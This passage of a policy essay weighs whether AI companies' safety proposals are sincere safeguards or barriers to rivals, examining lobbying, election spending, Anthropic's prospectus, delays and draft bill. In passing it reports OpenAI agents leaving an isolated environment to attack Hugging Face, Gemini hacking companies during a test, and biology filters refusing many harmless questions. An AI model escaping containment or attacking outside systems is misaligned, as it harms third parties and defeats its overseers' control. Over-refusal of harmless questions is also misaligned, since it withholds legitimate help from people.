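Provos thinks governments should concentrate on the steps between a model's advice and actual harm. An attacker still has to break into a computer system and move through it, whichever model helped. In his analysis of 70 security breaches, three basic protections would have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: requiring secure hardware to log in, allowing only approved programs to run, and blocking outgoing connections by default. These protections work against human attackers, American models and Chinese models alike, and they don't keep any AI developer out of the market.

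Provos makes a similar argument about biology. Making a dangerous virus takes materials and laboratory skill, so a government can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and can set enforceable standards for laboratories. He points out that Anthropic supports these measures but describes them as "priorities and directions", while its proposed controls on models include detailed thresholds and penalties. His complaint is fair, because if Anthropic's main worry is a pandemic, it should put as much effort into DNA screening as into rules for its competitors.

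Good downstream controls could even remove the case for testing models. In the laboratory example, suppose DNA screening prevented 90% of the $10 billion in expected harm. Tests that prevented 80% of the remaining $1 billion would avoid $800 million in harm, and even the shared laboratory would cost more than that.

But nobody has shown that screening would stop 90% of attempts, and the calculation assumes that a model that can help design a virus couldn't also help evade the screening. Provos's figure for computer breaches leaves up to 35% of them unhindered, and it covers past attacks, most of them by people rather than AI. Many companies are slow to fix even the software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so they may be equally slow to install his protections.

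Loss of control is an even harder problem for Provos's approach. He wrote on 18 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was supposed to keep those agents in an isolated environment, so network controls had already failed at a company with plenty of money and security expertise. Better controls at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, but it makes little sense to ask every possible victim to prepare for such agents while asking nothing of the company that creates them.

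Governments should strengthen downstream controls first where they can, because those harm competition least. Rules on models can cover the remaining risks, and legislators should review those rules as screening and security improve. Provos accepts that precaution in biology is justified and that nobody can recall a released pathogen, so his argument for replacing model controls would be stronger once the alternatives were working.

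### The complaint that companies ask for too little

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think Amodei's proposals are much too weak. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need government approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

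Sanders and Casar have defined superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Someone could argue that this covered models already on sale. The announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition, under which AI must exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, an ability that would be very difficult to test for safely.

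When Amodei published his proposals on 30 November, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams (2026) collected similar reactions. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that developers might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably judge a model's future dangers.

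Bullock liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill it had backed was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure this draft was better than passing nothing. He also reported that Amodei answered a similar critic by citing costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Those choices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't make the draft stronger.

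These critics make it harder to dismiss safety rules as something incumbents invented for their own benefit. Sanders complains about "Big Tech CEOs" writing their own rules, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his bill, although it would stop much of their employers' work. The employees' support is hard to explain as a plan to protect market share, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

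The bill could still affect competition in ways its sponsors might dislike. A pause, like a slow approval process, would favor incumbents if their existing models stayed on sale. But incumbents would be unable to develop better ones, and developers behind the frontier could catch up if the pause let them keep working.

Whether a ban is justified depends on what it would prevent and what people would give up. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells AI and his forecast is optimistic, but even a small chance that he is right is a strong reason against a long pause. The ban would also prevent less harm if other countries carried on, which is why the bill would require the US government to seek international agreements. But if Westover and Sheffield are right that tests can't identify dangerous models, Amodei's approval scheme is less safe than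 a ban.

The UK tests found dangerous behavior in Astra before its release, which is some evidence that testing can work, though passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is safe. A limited scheme of tests and delays therefore seems better than a permanent ban, as long as the tests still find problems that developers can fix. If developers approached superintelligence and evaluators could no longer tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the argument for stopping would be much stronger, even if stopping left the current leaders in front.

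## How to tell a safeguard from a barrier to rivals

Outsiders can't see an AI company's motives for requesting a safety rule, but they can check whom the rule burdens, what the company was already doing, and whether it tells lawmakers and investors the same thing it tells the public. Six tests cover most of these checks, and each mainly addresses one of the three questions that people combine when they use the word "moat".

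| Test | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|
| Does the rule bind its proposer at least as tightly as its rivals? | Effect |
| Did the company bear the cost before others had to? | Motive |
| Does independent evidence support the danger? | Justification |
| Would a less exclusionary rule protect as well? | Justification |
| Would the measure make business sense if no rival were hurt? | Motive |
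| Do the company's private lobbying and investor statements match its public ones? | Motive |

### How each test can mislead

A rule that binds rivals more tightly than the company proposing it deserves suspicion. But even a rule with the same terms for everyone can impose very different burdens. In the earlier example, a testing law cost both developers $7 billion, and the incumbent still came out $13 billion ahead because the challenger stayed away. The useful comparison is between each firm's profits with and without the rule. An unequal rule may also be fair. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw them later, which is a reason to test that model more strictly beforehand.

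If a company pays for safety before any law requires it, while its competitors don't, that suggests it believes in the danger. But the spending also gives it a reason to want the law. In the example, an incumbent that already tested its models gained $20 billion when the law began to apply to its rival. Timing helps to distinguish the two motives. Money spent when nobody expected a law is better evidence of sincerity than money spent a month before a hearing, provided that outsiders can confirm the company spent it.

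Evidence of danger is most convincing from people who neither sell the model nor compete with it, but a developer's embarrassing admissions can be convincing too. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company trying to advertise its model's power is unlikely to have waited four months for a reporter to ask. A lack of independent evidence is harder to interpret, because developers control most of the access to their models. Even strong evidence of a danger doesn't show that a particular rule would reduce it.

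Critics can nearly always imagine a gentler rule that would work as well, and some propose one because they expect it to be weak. Anyone who proposes an alternative should therefore estimate what it would cost and what it would miss, as was done for the shared laboratory in the previous section.

The question about business sense comes from antitrust, where the US Justice Department has argued in court that a company excludes rivals unlawfully when its conduct would make no economic sense except for the harm to competition. Safety complicates this test, because giving up money to protect strangers doesn't make economic sense for a company either. The two kinds of conduct differ in who gains. In the example, profit fell for the developer that paid to screen requests and rose for the rival that didn't, so excluding rivals is a poor explanation for conduct like that.

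Private statements can differ from public ones for innocent reasons. A lobbyist's draft may be a compromise that the company hopes will pass, and a prospectus lists remote risks because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit. Leaks also distort the comparison by making a company whose papers reach the press look more hypocritical than one whose papers stay private.

### What the companies asked for

The simple moat theory predicts that the leading developers would support strict safety laws and challengers would oppose them. Their positions on three state laws and on federal preemption, which would override such laws, mostly don't seem to fit this prediction.

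| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead | Welcomed it after it passed | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Criticized the drafting, then welcomed it | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025; proposed overriding some in 2026 |
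| Google | Objected | Its trade groups objected | Its trade groups objected | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Objected | Its trade groups objected; called the final law a positive step | Its trade groups objected | Supported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticized | Its founders funded a campaign against the author | Supported |

The theory that established developers support safety rules to keep rivals out fits the opposition to SB 1047 from Meta, which was giving its models away, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. But OpenAI and Google should also have supported the bill if they wanted to keep challengers out, and they didn't. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, although his company xAI was then about a year old and the theory predicts that a challenger would oppose it.

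OpenAI told the bill's sponsor that such rules should be federal, so it may have preferred a federal barrier to a Californian one. But when it wrote to the White House seven months later, it proposed voluntary cooperation with the government, which would not have kept any rival out, and asked for relief from state laws.

Anthropic fits the theory better, but not perfectly. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, its state senate sponsor, replied that he had designed the act not to apply to them. Clark's complaint is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden small competitors, but the evidence is weak if the law didn't cover them anyway.

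OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the clearest example of a company asking for one thing in public and another in private. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. That month he also said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. *Time* published the white paper in June 2023.

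Lobbying is only an attempt to influence regulation, so *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) is too quick to call the white paper an example of regulatory capture. The final AI Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it imposes separate duties on them. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and the lighter treatment also spared smaller developers.

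### Capture that weakens the rules

Under the definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a policy is regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence helped bring it about. This includes weaker rules that companies lobbied for, if those rules harm the public. It doesn't include a good law that Anthropic helped to pass, however much money Anthropic made from it.

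In interviews, 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals and neglected others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others or supply the standards by which officials judge them. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine the selective release of information.

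Seventeen interviews are too few to show how often any of this works, and none of the experts came from industry. The study also predates the lobbying of 2026. Still, if the leading companies had been visibly pushing for strict rules to shut out competitors, some of these experts would probably have named that as their main worry.

Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz. A company that would profit from having no rules can use the public's fear of corporate influence to argue against them. A LessWrong post calls this *reverse regulatory capture* in its title. Such an accusation may still be true, but it needs the same scrutiny as a request for regulation.

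Ball thinks technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades, though he says large ones have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. He now works for OpenAI, which is a reason to check his claim, but the table supports it. He also expects industries that AI threatens, such as law, health care and education, to put pressure on an AI regulator. A licensing agency could end up protecting doctors and lawyers from AI rather than protecting one developer from another.

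### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry's political money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It had $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its opponent, Public First Action, raised $80 million to support candidates who want more oversight, half of it from Anthropic. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up a separate committee, partly to fight state AI rules.

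| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his primary even though his side spent nearly twice as much. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

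Donors gave large sums outside these groups too. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, and he abandoned a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the group's campaign against Bores.

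OpenAI's president funded the campaign against the man who wrote a safety law, which would not have happened if the industry's leaders saw such laws as a shared moat. Anthropic's donations fit the moat theory, but they also fit a sincere wish for regulation. They were also cheap for the company, since $40 million is, by my arithmetic, a little over five hours of its third-quarter revenue.

A federal bill has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, so stopping or diluting one is easier than passing it. That favors companies that want weak rules over any that want strict ones to keep rivals out.

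### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic deserves the closest look because it has asked for the most safeguards. It filed to sell shares in October 2026 and went public on 19 November, so it had to describe its safety work to investors who wanted to know what that work would cost.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that didn't limit themselves in the same way. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a draft, called the returns on its safety spending unclear and didn't say how much it spent. Anthropic had said elsewhere that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its research computing went to safety.

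These warnings are evidence against the idea that Anthropic's own safeguards are a moat, since a moat should help a company keep its lead. They are weaker evidence about the laws Anthropic supports, because they concern rivals without such limits, and a law could impose some on them. Anthropic also told investors that the market would reward safe and reliable AI. If so, the safeguards would make business sense even if they didn't hurt any competitor.

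Anthropic told investors roughly what it tells everyone else about the danger of AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a large enough accident. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so the prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a speech would be, but the same legal risk makes prospectuses lean toward pessimism. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

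Anthropic's statements and conduct are less consistent on the pace of development. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. In September, Amodei had called for slowing frontier development, and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days later. The two positions are compatible if he meant that everyone should slow down together, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing.

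Outside shareholders would struggle to make Anthropic abandon a costly safeguard. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a share controlled by its co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The founders therefore couldn't claim that investors forced them if the company put profit first.

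### The delays and the dropped pledge

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, about 2% of its staff, to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders.

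A delay is expensive when new models bring in most of the money. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But the company can use the idle chips to serve customers during the delay, so it won't lose six weeks of revenue.

The delay is a poor moat because developers that don't wait gain ground on Anthropic. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the delay is real. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical software engineer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The prospectus had also already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so the essay that presented the delay as a new step was partly repeating old news. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about its 14-day wait too, because the company decides what counts as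 exempt safety research.

The announcement may even have helped Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't regard the six-week delay as a disaster. But we can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay. Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining the MSCI indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

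Tech Trenches also lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and funding rounds and finds that the dates are often close together. I don't put much weight on this, because Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come near one or the other.

The dropped pledge is more damaging. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its 2023 promise to pause development if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The new policy relies on published, nonbinding goals. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and faced a serious risk of catastrophe, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

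In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an earlier retreat, in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without keeping a 2023 promise. The company had promised to fully define its next level of safeguards before it reached a model as risky as that one. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked.

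Kaplan's argument for dropping the pledge is sound but incomplete. As the earlier examples show, a developer that waits alone loses business while its rival's model remains dangerous. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge, and advertised it as something that set the company apart. If a company drops a commitment once it becomes expensive, that commitment is poor evidence of what the company will do next time.

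Anthropic has behaved better than its new policy requires. In an October reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but held back a general release until June, and so probably lost much of a lead of several months. Anthropic was therefore already withholding its best model in February, the same month it gave up its promise to pause alone. Withholding a model from customers is less of a sacrifice than pausing development, because the company can keep working on the next one.

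Amodei also listed Anthropic's biology filters, which block so many harmless questions that competitors use this as a selling point. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that a new release would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the only change was that the filters got better at recognizing harmless questions, protection did not fall. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

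### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately offering members of Congress a draft federal safety law. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

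Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the bill's threshold for stopping it. Anthropic didn't invent the bill's numbers, which the House discussion draft of June 2026 also used to define a catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The House draft used them to decide which dangers a developer had to plan for, while Anthropic's bill also made them a condition for stopping a model. That condition is much harder to meet because officials would have to show that the harm was imminent.

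The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those rules include parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

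Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Bullock's sympathetic explanation that the draft was weakest on emergency shutdowns and the power to write detailed rules because a hostile president could easily use both against a company he disliked. This fear was reasonable, since the administration had suspended Fable four months earlier. Mowshowitz concluded, more harshly, that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

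Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a power to block even the training and internal use of dangerous models, and said states should be free to go further than federal law.

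Perhaps Anthropic changed its mind after the criticism and the Democrats' victory in the midterms, or perhaps it asks for more in public than it wants from Congress. Tech Trenches notes that the November essay named no bill or sponsor for its speed limit. If Anthropic now gives Congress a draft as strong as the essay, a change of mind will look more likely. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the spending doesn't show what its lobbyists asked for.

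The private draft complicates both sides of the moat argument. Someone trying to exclude competitors probably wouldn't write a bill that made models so hard to block. But a company might well write one like it to protect itself and the rest of the industry from stricter states and an unpredictable president. Wei and colleagues would count that as capture if it left the public less safe.

### Five measures compared

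In the table, "missing" means that the evidence an outsider would need is not public.

| Test | SB 53 | Approval before release | Limits on open-weight models | Restricted cyber access | Agreed pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the proposer as tightly? | Yes | On paper, but waiting hurts a new firm more | No, closed models stay on sale | No, the developer can still use the model | Yes, if it signs |
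| Bore the cost first? | Yes, though the cost is small | Partly, through evaluators who have no veto | No, if it sells only closed models | Yes, in lost sales; amount missing | Partly, in delays that outsiders can't check |
| Independent evidence of danger? | Good on hacking and loss of control, weak on biology | The same | Some on weak safeguards; evidence of actual harm missing | Good | Some on faster progress; evidence that a slower pace is safer missing |
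| Would a less exclusionary rule protect as well? | None obvious | Probably, with deadlines and shared testing | Often, by testing the worst version a user could make | Partly, with outside review of refusals | Possibly, with a waiting period set by Congress |
| Business sense if no rival is hurt? | Yes, it costs little and may reassure buyers | Missing | Missing | Partly, if selected customers pay more | Yes, if research savings are large; amount missing |
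| Private and public statements match? | Not fully, since Anthropic's draft would override parts of it | No, Anthropic's draft was weaker than its essay | Unclear, OpenAI described its 2025 proposal in two ways | Missing | Partly; what the companies told each other is missing |

SB 53 does best, largely because it requires so little. It would do little to keep rivals out, even if every company behind it had hoped it would, but it is also a fairly weak safeguard. Anthropic says it argued for a stronger version.

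Whether requiring approval before release is a safeguard or a barrier depends mostly on details such as deadlines and who does the testing. If buyers would pay more for an approved model, even a company with no rivals would have a reason to want approval, but nobody knows whether they would. Anthropic has argued since June that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, so its support isn't new, but its private draft makes it hard to know how much power it wants the government to have.

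Among safeguards, limits on open-weight models are the worst for competition. The companies that propose them mostly sell closed models, and would keep selling them while their cheapest competitors left the market. Such limits therefore need to be justified by evidence of danger. Limiting a single model that failed a worst-case test could be justified, but a ban on all open models, or all Chinese ones, would shut out safe models along with dangerous ones.

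Restricted cyber access is unusual because the evidence of danger is strong and the competitive effect falls mostly on companies other than AI developers. Amodei says that releasing Mythos to everyone would have made more economic sense. But Nolan (2026) reported in April that Anthropic might charge its chosen partners about five times what it charges for Opus. At that price, one partner would bring in about as much revenue as five Opus customers with the same usage, which would suit a company that was short of chips. The restriction may therefore have cost Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. An outsider would need to know which companies Anthropic turned away, and why, to check whether it chose partners fairly.

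The evidence on agreed pacing has the widest gaps. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a precise figure would show only that development had sped up. A critic would also want to know how much each company expected to save on research and what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said to one another before Amodei's September essay. The FTC could demand records of those talks if its investigation extends to them.
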